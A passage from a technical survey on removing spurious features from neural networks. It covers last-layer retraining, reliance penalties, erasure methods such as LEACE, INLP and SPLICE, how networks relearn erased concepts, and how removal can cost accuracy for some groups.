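Moving the activations along the concept's direction $v$ has zero effect on the output exactly when the network's own weights $w$ are perpendicular to $v$. A probe's accuracy depends on how well the activations with and without the concept separate, not on $w$. The researcher trains the probe's weights separately, so a probe can use a direction that the network ignores.

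The probe weights that best detect a concept can also point in a different direction from the one in which the activation moves when the concept appears. In the earlier two-coordinate example with water and brightness, the best linear classifier for water had the direction $(0.8, -0.6)$, while the averages of the two groups differed along $(1, 0)$. Suppose a developer makes the score insensitive to the classifier's direction by choosing $w = (0.6, 0.8)$. The score still rises by 1.2 from the average land picture at $(-1, 0)$ to the average water picture at $(1, 0)$. With $w = (0, 1)$, which is perpendicular to the difference between the averages, the score doesn't change.

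### Retraining the last layer

If a network encodes both the bird and the background, a developer may be able to repair it by changing only how the last layer weighs them. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether networks that seem to rely on the background still encode the bird. They trained one on a perfectly confounded version of Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures, but rose to 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds on grey. So the network had learned to recognise the birds, but the background had more influence on its predictions.

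The network may have learned about birds from ImageNet, the large collection of everyday photographs it was first trained on. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on *Dominoes*, a dataset of images with a 0 or a 1 on top and a harder picture below. Under perfect confounding, these networks relied entirely on the digit on top, and their worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new last layer could still recover the lower picture well when it was another digit or an item of clothing, but not when it was a photograph of a car or truck. Reweighting works only if the core feature is in the activations, and perfect confounding with a much easier signal can keep the network from encoding it.

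Their repair, Deep Feature Reweighting, fits a new linear last layer on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from every group, and keeps all the other layers fixed. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, reproduced it on Waterbirds and on photographs of skin lesions. In the skin data, 46% of the benign training pictures show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones do.

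| Group | Before | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 72.86% | 92.55% |
| Landbird on water | 86.49% | 91.33% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.38% | 85.84% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.29% | 77.72% |

The gain on Waterbirds is large, considering that retraining leaves the activations unchanged. The skin result is less impressive than it looks. Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rose to 85.84%, but they define the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy before retraining. After retraining, accuracy is lowest for benign lesions without a patch, at 77.72%.

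Le and colleagues also looked at individual neurons in the last layer before the output. Some responded only to the patch, and retraining gave these a weight of zero. Others responded only to the lesion. A third kind responded to the lesion when there was no patch but switched to the patch when there was one, and retraining kept some of these. This part of the evidence relies on heatmaps, which they acknowledge may be inaccurate.

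In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) directly measured the remaining reliance, using a version of Dominoes with a digit above a colour photograph. They replaced the photograph with one from another image and recorded how much the network's output changed, then did the same for the digit. The photograph's share of the total change was 69.9% in the original network and 81.6% after retraining the last layer. It was 95.6% in a network trained on data with no spurious correlation.

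Chew and Wang trace most of the shortfall to average pooling. A convolutional network produces grids of numbers, with one number per location in the image, then averages each grid into a single number. If one grid has a 6 where the digit is and a 2 where the photograph is, the last layer receives only their average, 4. It can give that number more or less weight, but it can't separate the two parts. When they replaced the plain average with a learned weighting of the locations, the photograph's share rose to 95.2%.

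### Training with a penalty on reliance

Last-layer retraining needs labelled examples from every group, which a perfectly confounded training set cannot supply. Fel and colleagues work at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability methods commercially and so has an interest in their success. Their method adds a penalty to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{R}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\nu(z, v)^2\big]$$

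Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the ordinary task loss, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\nu$ measures how much the score depends on the concept direction $v$. They tried seven versions of $\nu$. The table shows four of them applied to screener B, for a woman with 3 units of experience.

| Penalty | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | rate at which the score changes along $v$ | −0.5 |
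| Gradient × Input | that rate times the activation's coordinate along $v$ | −0.5 × 1 = −0.5 |
| Deletion | score minus the score with the coordinate at 0 | 5.5 − 6 = −0.5 |
| Shuffle | score with another applicant's coordinate (here a man's) minus the score | 6.5 − 5.5 = 1 |

For screener A, all four values are 0. Fel and colleagues prove that for a linear score on fixed activations, all seven penalties are zero under the same condition, $\langle w, v\rangle = 0$. The penalties can differ if the score is nonlinear or the activations can change during training.

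The experiment used a purpose-built Waterbirds set. In its 2,066 training images, every waterbird appears on water and every landbird on land, while each of its 256 test birds appears on both backgrounds. The experiment used DINOv2, a general-purpose image network that someone else had already trained. To find the background direction, 64 further birds were pasted onto both backgrounds, and the difference between each bird's two activations was averaged across the birds. This method needs no labels of bird type, but a developer must still be able to find or make a few pictures of waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, which the training set lacks.

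Without a penalty, worst-group accuracy was 51.6%. When all of the network's layers could change and the penalty acted on the last one, it rose to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the penalty. These figures are averages of three runs. Accuracy also depended on which direction was penalised. On fixed activations, penalising the difference between averages gave about 90%, while using the weights of a probe gave about 80%, which fits the argument about water and brightness.

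The penalties reached similar accuracies in different ways. After training with Gradient, the probe that had detected the background at the start still had an AUC near 1. The network still encoded the background but no longer relied on it. After training with the most accurate penalties, the same probe performed close to chance and a newly trained nonlinear probe failed too, so the network had probably stopped encoding the background. Gradient × Input is a product, so training can bring it to zero either by making the score insensitive to the direction or by stopping the activation from varying along it. A developer who wants the concept to stay readable, for example to check on it later, can prevent the second change by not letting the penalty adjust the activation.

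The results so far come from the method's developers and concern a simple dataset. But they show that a repair can succeed while the concept remains fully readable, and that penalizing reliance on the concept can erase it even when erasure is not an objective.

### Compensation within the same pass

Ablating one component of a language model can seem to have less effect than it should because other components respond to it. Researchers have repeatedly found that later components then contribute more to the original answer, which they call self-repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation is a Dose*, dispute that anything is repaired. They argue that the later component always had the same fixed influence, and that ablation only reveals it.

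Suppose one component adds 4 to the output, and a later one subtracts half of whatever the first adds, so the output is 2. Ablating the first component removes its 4, but the later one then subtracts nothing, so the output falls by only 2. An observer who expected a fall of 4 could conclude that something else had made up the difference, although no weight changed and no component switched on.

A single ablation can't distinguish this from a true backup, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the intervention by degrees. They asked four language models whether statements were true, and paired each statement with a false or true twin that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. They set these neurons to values between the one for the statement (dose $\lambda = 1$) and the one for its twin ($\lambda = -1$), with $\lambda = 0$ halfway. Zero, mean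 and resampling ablation also land somewhere on this scale, at a dose that varies from prompt to prompt. For each later component $r$ they then measured its contribution $E_r$ to the verdict:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Most of the components followed a straight line, whereas a backup that switches on only when the signal is lost would show a flat stretch and then a jump. Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the neurons that carried the verdict. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at the doses in between fairly well. In GPT-2 Small, an older model used in much of the research on self-repair, seven of the ten testable attention heads followed the same rule.

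This is good evidence that much apparent self-repair is a fixed counterweight. It doesn't show that all of it is, because Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 components chosen for writing words related to truth and falsity, and 13 of them failed the test. The straight line also holds only for values between those of a statement and its twin.

A counterweight and a backup call for different responses from someone removing a spurious feature. A counterweight only makes the drop in the output smaller, whereas a backup carries the removed signal to the output. In the earlier example with the output $\max(a_1, a_2)$, if both components respond to the lake, the output still depends on it after the ablation of $a_1$. To test for this dependence, one can swap the background after the ablation and see whether the answer changes. Other routes can carry much of the effect. When Ahmad and colleagues gave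 the main neurons their twin's values, 43–47% of the effect on the verdict remained.

### Relearning after pruning

A different risk is that further training can rebuild a removed concept. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, trained small language models to find names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked each model's neurons by how much their responses to place names differed from their responses to other words, pruned the top half by setting their weights to zero, and retrained the model on the same task.

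For DistilBERT, a model with 66 million parameters, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that penalizes both missed names and false alarms) fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After only two more passes through the training data, it had recovered to 0.915. The neurons that responded most to place names were now in earlier layers, and many of them had responded to related concepts before the pruning.

The experiment shows how quickly a model can recover, but it is a severe test. The retraining task was to find names, including place names, so it rewarded relearning the concept that Lo and colleagues had removed. The pruning was also crude, because removing half the neurons damages much more than one concept. In another small model, DistilGPT2, pruning the same number of neurons at random did more harm than pruning those for place names, so the drop in performance is a weak sign of how well the pruning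 targeted the concept. A developer who switches off a gender latent is in a similar position to Lo and colleagues if they then fine-tune the model on data where gender predicts the label, but not if they leave the weights alone.

### Re-encoding along a new direction

Fel and colleagues calculated the background direction once and penalised only that direction during training. Worst-group accuracy rose, but the difference between the water and land averages turned away from the original direction, and the penalty had no effect on the new one.

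They explain this with a small linear model. Let an encoder turn the input into an activation, let a fixed projection $P$ remove the direction of an unwanted input feature $x_u$, and let a readout with weights $w$ produce the output. The encoder's weights for $x_u$ then change during training as

$$\dot{W}_u = -(Pw)\, \mathbb{E}[\delta\, x_u]$$

where $\delta$ is the output minus the correct answer. Suppose the encoder writes the core input feature $x_c$ into coordinate 1 and $x_u$ into coordinate 2. The two are independent with variance 1, and the training labels equal $x_c + 0.5\,x_u$. After the projection removes coordinate 2, the output is just $x_c$ and the error is $-0.5\,x_u$. With a readout weight of 1 on coordinate 1 and a step size of 0.1, the next training step raises the encoder's weight from $x_u$ to coordinate 1 from 0 to 0.05. Coordinate 1 now contains $x_c + 0.05\,x_u$, and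 the output has begun to depend on $x_u$ again.

The network starts to encode the unwanted input feature again at the first training step after the removal, provided that its error still correlates with that feature. If it already fits its training labels without the feature, training doesn't restore the encoding. Any new encoding appears in the direction that the readout uses for the core feature, so removing it again also removes some of the core feature.

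One countermeasure is to recalculate the direction during training. Fel and colleagues did so every 100 steps in their main experiments. In a separate test with Gradient × Input, recalculating every 50 steps kept up with the changes, and worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95%. When they recalculated only every 5,000 steps, the model's reliance returned each time.

Very frequent removal also has a drawback, because the network can keep using the feature in a nonlinear form. In a small artificial network, Fel and colleagues repeatedly refitted a projection that removed the unwanted direction. When they refitted it every 10 steps or more often, a linear probe found almost no trace of the feature, but the network's accuracy stayed at 0.80. Without the feature, accuracy could have reached at most 0.652, so the network was clearly still using it, in a form that only a nonlinear probe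 could detect. When they refitted every 20 steps or less often, a linear encoding had time to grow back. This was a single run of a toy network, so these step counts don't carry over to real ones.

### Survival in the covariance

A concept can also remain in the layer where the erasure took place. Fel and colleagues applied LEACE, which makes the group averages equal, at the ninth block of a trainable DINOv2. The original background probe then had an AUC of 0.44 and a newly fitted linear probe 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. The activations of the water and land pictures still spread in different directions around their shared average, because LEACE does not equalize the groups' covariances.

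The next layers can turn such a pattern back into a linear one. In the earlier four-point example, the two coordinates, each 1 or −1, are equal in the first group and opposite in the second. A layer with the common nonlinearity $\max(0, x)$ can compute absolute values, since $|x| = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$. It can therefore compute

$$m(z_1, z_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|z_1 + z_2| - |z_1 - z_2|\big)$$

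which is 1 for every point in the first group and −1 for every point in the second. In DINOv2, linear probes could read the background again within two layers of the erasure. The four-point example made this a theoretical possibility, and here it happened in a network of realistic size.

A linear readout directly after a layer can't use information that only a nonlinear probe can read from that layer. When Fel and colleagues removed the nonlinear layer above the projection in their artificial network, accuracy fell to 0.50, although a nonlinear probe could still read the unwanted feature.

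### What a claim of removal has to specify

"The probe no longer detects the background" can describe very different situations. Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels of monitoring, ordered by how much of the original probe a tester may change.

| Level | Detector | What it shows if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | The original linear probe, unchanged | The concept is still readable in the old way |
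| L2 | A new linear probe at the same layer | The concept is linearly readable, perhaps along a new direction |
| L3 | A new nonlinear probe at the same layer | The layer encodes the concept in some form |
| L4 | A probe at another layer | The concept is readable elsewhere in the network |
| L5 | A separate model that examines the input or output | The input or output reveals the concept, whatever the network encodes |

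After LEACE was applied at the ninth block, L1 and L2 failed, but L3 and L4 still succeeded. Someone who tested only the original probe would have reported that LEACE had worked. When a penalty acts on a fixed direction, L1 can fail while L2 succeeds.

None of the levels measures reliance. Under the Gradient penalty, for example, L1 succeeded although the network had largely stopped using the background. A claim about reliance needs a test on the output, such as the share of test birds whose classification changes when only the background does. A failed probe can support the claim that the network doesn't rely on a feature if the probe is at least as powerful as the layers that follow, because those layers then can't extract what the probe missed. A linear probe may be enough just before a linear last layer, but it isn't enough at the ninth block.

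An informative claim therefore specifies the concept, the layer, the kind of probe, and whether the tester fitted the probe after the intervention and tested it on new data. It also specifies whether the network has been trained since, and on what. For the DINOv2 experiment, such a claim would be much narrower than "we removed the background", but other people could check it. It could read: "After LEACE at block 9, a refitted linear probe detects the background with an AUC of 0.59 at that block, and a nonlinear probe with more than 0.98."

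Even if every probe in the table fails to detect the concept, the network could still encode it. Fel and colleagues point out that training might spread a concept over several layers or, in a language model, over several word positions, where a probe that reads one activation at a time could miss it.

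## What removal costs, and who bears it

Completely removing a spurious feature can make a model worse, even when everyone agrees that the feature is irrelevant to the task. A post on the Stanford AI Lab blog gives three possible causes. The core features may be too noisy for the model to rely on alone, as when an object is blurred and the background helps to identify it. The removal may also damage the core features, as erasure does when two directions overlap. Finally, without the feature, the model may make different assumptions about inputs unlike any in its training data.

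### A regression with one training example

*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) studies the third cause in a setting that excludes the other two. Each input is a list $z$ of core values that exactly determine the right answer, $y = \theta^{\star} \cdot z$. The spurious value $s = \beta^{\star} \cdot z$ is also determined by $z$, so it adds no information, and deleting it leaves $z$ unchanged. There are fewer training examples than core values, so many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training picks the set with the smallest sum of squares, which gradient descent tends to find in such problems.

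Suppose there are two core values, $z_1$ and $z_2$, with true weights $(2, 2)$. The only training input is $(1, 0)$, with the answer 2. Let the spurious value be $s = z_1 + 2z_2$, which is 1 for this input. A model without $s$ learns the weights $(2, 0)$, because a weight on $z_2$ would increase the sum of squared weights without improving the fit. On the new input $(0, 1)$, it predicts 0 instead of 2. A model with $s$ can fit the training example with a weight of 1 on $z_1$ and 1 on $s$, which lowers the sum of squared weights from 4 to 2. On the new input, $s$ is 2, so this model correctly predicts 2, and removing $s$ raises the error from 0 to 2.

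Now let $s = z_1 - 2z_2$. The training example is the same as before, since $s$ is still 1, so the model learns the same weights. But on the input $(0, 1)$, $s$ is −2, so the model predicts −2 and is off by 4. Here removing $s$ halves the error.

The training example contains no information about $z_2$, so it doesn't determine the weight on $z_2$. The model without $s$ gives $z_2$ a weight of zero, while the model with $s$ gives it the same weight it has in the formula for $s$. If that weight is $\alpha$, the error on $(0, 1)$ is $|\alpha - 2|$ with $s$ and 2 without it, so removing $s$ increases the error whenever $\alpha$ is between 0 and 4.

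Khani and Liang's main theorem extends this to any number of core values. Let $\Pi$ be the projection onto the directions that the training inputs cover. The weight that the model gives to $s$ is

$$w = \frac{\theta^{\star\top} \Pi \beta^{\star}}{1 + \beta^{\star\top} \Pi \beta^{\star}}$$

which is 2 / (1 + 1) = 1 in the example. Let $t$ and $b$ be the parts of $\theta^{\star}$ and $\beta^{\star}$ in the unseen directions, and let $\Sigma$ be the average of $zz^\top$ over a group of test inputs. Removing $s$ raises the average squared error on that group exactly when

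$$w^2\, b^\top \Sigma\, b < 2w\, b^\top \Sigma\, t$$

Since $\Sigma$ differs between groups, the same removal can help one group and harm another. With a third core value, true weights $(2, 2, 2)$, a training input $(1, 0, 0)$ and $s = z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3$, the model with $s$ effectively uses the weights $(2, 2, -2)$ and the model without it uses $(2, 0, 0)$. Removal therefore hurts a group whose inputs vary mainly in $z_2$ and helps a group whose inputs vary mainly in $z_3$. (The paper's text swaps these two groups, but its own numbers give this result.)

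Khani and Liang prove that such harm can occur even when the data is balanced so that the spurious feature no longer correlates with the label. For almost any list of labels and spurious values, they can construct core values for which removal helps on one test set and hurts on another, although both test sets have the same labels and spurious values as the training set. Harm is also possible when the label and the spurious feature depend on entirely different core values. These are existence proofs, so they don't show how often the harm occurs.

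Removal always helps by another measure, the worst error someone could cause by changing $s$ and leaving $z$ alone. In the first example, changing $s$ from 2 to −2 on the input $(0, 1)$ turns a perfect prediction into an error of 4. Keeping $s$ can help as long as its relation to the core values holds, but it leaves the model vulnerable if that relation breaks.

### Who gains and who loses

Khani and Liang also tested small nonlinear networks. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, people who wear earrings are more likely to wear lipstick. The network predicted lipstick from the picture, with or without an extra input stating whether the person wore earrings. It had only 1,000 labelled examples, and the accuracies are averages over 50 runs.

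| Group | Share of photographs | With the earring input | Without it | After self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |

In 1,000 photographs with these shares, after removal the model classifies about 35 fewer correctly among people who fit the correlation and about 25 more among those who don't. Average accuracy drops by one point, while worst-group accuracy rises by almost 26. Whether this is an improvement depends on which figure the developer cares about. The removal was also incomplete, because the earrings were still visible in the pictures.

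Khani and Liang studied toxic comment detection using Wikipedia comments that contain one of 17 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Chinese", and replaced the term with a placeholder. Accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%, but the classifier treated the terms much more equally. The largest gap in accuracy between terms shrank from 70.1 points to 28.4 on toxic comments, and from 20.5 points to 1.8 on non-toxic comments.

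The change was largest for comments containing "gay". Accuracy rose by 19 points on the harmless ones and fell by 40 on the toxic ones, so the classifier let through more harmless remarks but also more abuse. The drop can't all be due to unseen directions. Some comments are toxic only with a particular identity term, so replacing the term with the placeholder deletes relevant information. Some labels are biased (raters had marked "username is gay" as toxic), and a classifier that stops following them loses measured accuracy.

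A cleaner test used pairs of handwritten digits. The network had to classify the left digit, which matched the right one in 90% of pairs. Removing the right digit's label lowered accuracy from 96.6% to 94.8% on matching pairs and raised it from 53.4% to 64.1% on mismatched pairs. Overall accuracy fell by 0.6 points, and the difference shrank with more training data. This fits the theory, because more examples leave fewer directions unseen.

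### Self-training as a remedy

Khani and Liang propose a remedy that needs unlabelled data. The model with $s$ predicts answers for many unlabelled inputs, and a second model without $s$ trains on the original labels and these predictions. In the first regression example, the first model predicts 2 for the unlabelled input $(0, 1)$, and the second model learns the weights $(2, 2)$. It matches the first model's accuracy without needing $s$. If $s = z_1 - 2z_2$, the first model wrongly predicts −2 for that input, and the second model reproduces the error by learning $(2, -2)$.

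In the linear theory, the two models make identical predictions. Self-training did better than that on CelebA, where it recovered most of the lost average accuracy and kept nearly all the gains of the two groups that removal had helped. On the digit pairs, it restored overall accuracy to 92.7%, but largely at the expense of the minority, the mismatched pairs, where accuracy fell back from 64.1% to 56.7%. It helped little on toxic comments, which makes sense if much of the loss came from biased labels and deleted information.

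### When the probe picks up the task

In these experiments the spurious feature was a separate input or a word, so it was easy to delete. In a trained network, a developer first has to find the feature, often with a probe. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show that a probe for a concept can also use features of the main task, even if the concept's own features identify it perfectly.

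Suppose an activation has one coordinate for gender, positive for women, and one for profession, positive for nurses. The training data contain two women at $(1, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$ and two men at $(-1, -1)$ and $(-3, 1)$. The first coordinate alone is enough to identify gender. But many training methods tend to produce the probe with the largest margin, which is the distance from its boundary to the nearest point. A probe that uses only gender has a margin of 1, while one that weighs both coordinates equally has a margin of about 1.41. The points nearest to the first probe's boundary are $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, where both coordinates have the same sign, so using profession as well puts them further from the boundary. Kumar and colleagues prove that a maximum-margin probe uses the task features whenever those features also separate the concept at the nearest points.

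Projecting out this probe's direction turns the profession coordinate $z_2$ into $(z_2 - z_1)/2$. A frozen classifier that uses only the sign of $z_2$ was independent of gender before the projection but depends on it afterwards. It now receives −0.5 for a female nurse at $(2, 1)$ and misclassifies her as a professor, while it receives 1.5 for a male nurse at $(-2, 1)$ and classifies him correctly.

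Projecting out the difference between the group averages would have avoided the problem here, because the women average $(2, 0)$ and the men $(-2, 0)$. It would have failed if most of the women had been nurses and most of the men professors, because the averages would then have differed in profession too.

To test this on language models, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so the concept could not help them predict the label. A good removal method should not affect such a classifier. They then froze the classifier and applied INLP, which removes one probe direction after another. In one task, the classifier had to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Whenever the concept correlated with the label in the data used for removal, INLP eventually reduced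 the classifier to random guessing. On two Twitter datasets, with gender and race as the concepts, accuracy fell below 60%.

Stopping INLP early is not a safe alternative, because partial removal can make a classifier more sensitive to the concept. In a synthetic text task, Kumar and colleagues changed the concept directly and measured the effect on the output. When the concept and task labels agreed in 80% of examples, accuracy began to drop at iteration 27. By then, changing the concept shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP began. The finding also undermines the common practice of treating a drop in accuracy after erasure as evidence that the model used the concept, since accuracy dropped here in classifiers that hadn't used it.

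Adversarial training reduced reliance on negation in the contradiction task but left a substantial part of it, and on the other datasets it made little difference or even introduced reliance. Part of the difficulty is that nobody knows how low the probe's accuracy should go. If concept and task labels agree 80% of the time, a probe can predict the concept with 80% accuracy even from a representation that supports the task but doesn't contain the concept, so reaching 80% doesn't show that the concept is gone.

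Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the repaired classifier with a clean one, which does not use the spurious feature, on examples where the spurious correlation does not hold. If the clean classifier is right on 80% of these examples and the repaired one on 60%, the "spuriousness score" is $|1 - 60/80| = 0.25$. They conjecture that all removal methods based on probes fail in similar ways, but they tested only two, and their proofs assume that the activations stay fixed.

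### Erasure that preserves the task

SPLICE, the 2025 method of Holstege and colleagues, answers part of this criticism by protecting the task explicitly. If $\Sigma_{x,c}$ is the covariance of the activations with the concept and $\Sigma_{x,y}$ their covariance with the task label, the projection $P$ must satisfy

$$P\,\Sigma_{x,c} = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad P\,\Sigma_{x,y} = \Sigma_{x,y}$$

Among all projections that remove the covariance with gender and preserve the covariance with profession, SPLICE uses the one that changes the activations least. For example, suppose the covariance with gender is $(1, 1)$ and the covariance with profession is $(0, 1)$. A perpendicular projection turns the covariance with profession into $(-0.5, 0.5)$, so a frozen layer that uses only the second coordinate loses half of its covariance with profession. SPLICE maps $(z_1, z_2)$ to $(0, z_2 - z_1)$, which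 removes the covariance with gender and leaves the covariance with profession at $(0, 1)$. Under perfect confounding the two covariances are the same, so no projection can remove one and preserve the other.

Holstege and colleagues tested SPLICE on biographies from Bias in Bios, with gender as the concept, and on toxic comments in three languages, with language as the concept. They varied how strongly the concept correlated with the label in training, and tested on data without the correlation. After erasing the concept, they refitted the last layer with a penalty on large weights. The stronger the correlation, the more SPLICE outperformed LEACE and SAL, in both average and worst-group accuracy.

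They also applied all three methods to the last layer of frozen Llama language models, to stop the models from choosing "he" after "plumber" because of a stereotype without affecting the choice after "waiter", where the word itself indicates gender. The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" change when a profession's stereotype score or factual gender score rises by one unit. A value of 1 means no effect.

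| Model | Score | Original | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| | Factual | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| | Factual | 20.2 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| | Factual | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

All three methods nearly eliminate the stereotype effect, and SPLICE keeps the most factual information. But it still changes the factual effect substantially, increasing it by more than half in the two Llama 2 models and reducing it by almost a third in Llama 3. In a second test, where the models had to work out which of two professions a pronoun referred to, SPLICE improved accuracy more than the other two methods in two of three models. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers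 and that they have no theory of when preserving the covariance helps.

Other work suggests that erasing a concept does more harm to a task when the two overlap more closely. In an experiment in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, one task variable depended on the concept and two didn't. As the dependence grew, erasure destroyed more of the first variable but left the other two almost perfectly readable. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) reports that separating task and concept before erasure raised worst-group accuracy for every erasure method on all four datasets tested. Akbari and colleagues find that their nonlinear erasure does less harm in more capable language models, where task and concept are already further apart.

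On Bias in Bios, Saillenfest and Lemberger found that beyond a certain point, keeping fewer dimensions hid gender only slightly better but did much more damage to profession prediction.

### When another shortcut takes over

Real data usually contain several shortcuts, and suppressing one can make errors from another more frequent. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built a dataset called UrbanCars to study this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. Each picture shows a city car or a country car on an urban or rural background, with a second object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time. They measured how much accuracy drops when only the background, only the object or both fail to match. They report that even methods designed to combat shortcuts reduced reliance on one while increasing reliance on another.

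Khani and Liang's regression shows how this can happen. The true weights are $(2, 2, 2)$, the training input is $(1, 0, 0)$, and the two spurious values are $s_1 = z_1 - 3z_2$ and $s_2 = z_1 - 3z_3$. The smallest weights that fit are 2/3 each on $z_1$, $s_1$ and $s_2$. Removing $s_2$ raises the weight on $s_1$ to 1 and moves the effective weight on $z_2$ from −2 to −3, further from the true value of 2. In their CelebA experiment, removing hair colour as an extra input had a small effect, lowering accuracy for people with earrings but no lipstick from 37.0% to 33.3%.

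*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains how removing one spurious feature can expose errors from another without increasing the model's reliance on it. In a simple linear classifier, each feature adds a fixed amount to the score when it points to the right answer and subtracts that amount when it misleads. Suppose the amount is 1 for the core feature and 2 each for the background and a watermark. When only the watermark is misleading, the score is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1 and the answer is right. Removing the background lowers the score to 1 − 2 = −1 and makes the answer wrong, although the watermark's influence hasn't changed. The background had happened to offset the watermark's errors. When both are misleading, removing the background raises the score from −3 to −1, so the worst case improves while the group with only a misleading watermark does worse.

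Alavi found this pattern in a version of Waterbirds with watermarks, by randomising one or both shortcuts in the training pictures.

| Shortcuts randomised | Only watermark misleads | Only background misleads | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 91.9% | 66.5% |
| Background | 93.5% | – | 93.4% |
| Watermark | – | 86.2% | 85.8% |
| Both | – | – | 98.2% |

Worst-group accuracy improves at every step, but it doesn't measure the losses in the other groups. The experiment supports the theory, but Alavi discloses that AI tools helped develop the theory, draft the proofs and run the experiments, so an independent replication would be valuable.

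Khani and Liang's explanation applies only if the network is retrained, because the weight on the remaining shortcut has to grow. Alavi's can also apply when a repair only ablates a component and leaves the network frozen, since a group can lose the benefit of the ablated feature without any weight changing.

A developer can check for such losses only in groups defined by known shortcuts. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, and that adding a similar watermark to the test pictures reduced a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. In another of Alavi's experiments, cat and dog pictures contained eight artificial shortcuts. Randomising four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading.

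## Spurious as a statistical or causal property

All the repairs described so far require someone to decide first which feature to remove. A formal definition of "spurious" could in principle replace that decision, because two developers who disagreed about a latent could compute the answer from the data. Researchers have proposed several such definitions, mostly for input features and labels. These definitions also matter for internal features, since a latent that responds only to lakes is unwanted if lakes are an unwanted input feature.

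### Association without causation

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one without a direct causal explanation. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) cites a 1954 paper by Herbert Simon for this usage. For an input feature $X$ and a label $Y$, it means that $P(Y \mid X = x)$ varies with $x$ but $P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X = x))$ does not, where "do" again means setting a value by hand. Setting $Y$ by hand must not change $X$ either.

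Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. Both the tidal range and the brightness of the night depend on the phase of the moon. Tides are largest around full moon and new moon, so very bright and very dark nights have large tides and half-lit nights have small ones. Changing either one, for example by damming the sea or turning on floodlights, would not change the other, so the correlation is spurious. Yet someone with only a light meter could use it to predict the tides reasonably well, and it will hold for as long as the moon keeps its orbit. Bell and Wang also show a correlation between the moon's phase and air pollution that appeared by chance in one sample and disappeared in a new one. Both correlations are spurious under the definition, although only the second would mislead a forecaster.

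Under a causal definition, a feature that most people would want to remove can also count as non-spurious. Suppose a company trains a résumé screener on its recruiters' past decisions, and the recruiters preferred men. Gender was then a direct cause of the label "hired", so its correlation with the label isn't spurious by this definition.

Applying the definition requires knowing what causes what. Bell and Wang point out that a training set is a fixed snapshot of the world that nobody can intervene on, and that researchers disagree about how far causes can be inferred from such data.

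*Navigating Shortcuts* formally defines spurious correlations without referring to causes. A correlation between an input feature $f_i$ and the target is spurious if $f_i \notin F_{\text{relevant}}$, the set of features relevant to solving the task in the intended way. The strength of the correlation doesn't matter, so the definition also covers perfect confounding. But someone still has to decide which features are relevant, which was the original problem.

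### Words that predict the label on their own

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a criterion that needs only counts. They argue that in tasks that require understanding language, no single input feature should reveal anything about the label by itself. With two labels, this means

$$p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5 \quad \text{for every } i$$

where $x_i$ might be the presence of a particular word. Every correlation between a single word and the label is then spurious. Eisenstein notes that the criterion generalises to independence between each input feature and the label, which also covers datasets with unequal classes.

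Gardner and colleagues use the word "amazing" as an example, but "excellent" works just as well. The counts below, for 1,000 film reviews, are invented.

| | Positive | Negative | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contains "excellent"** | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| **Does not contain it** | 410 | 490 | 45.6% |
| **All reviews** | 500 | 500 | 50% |

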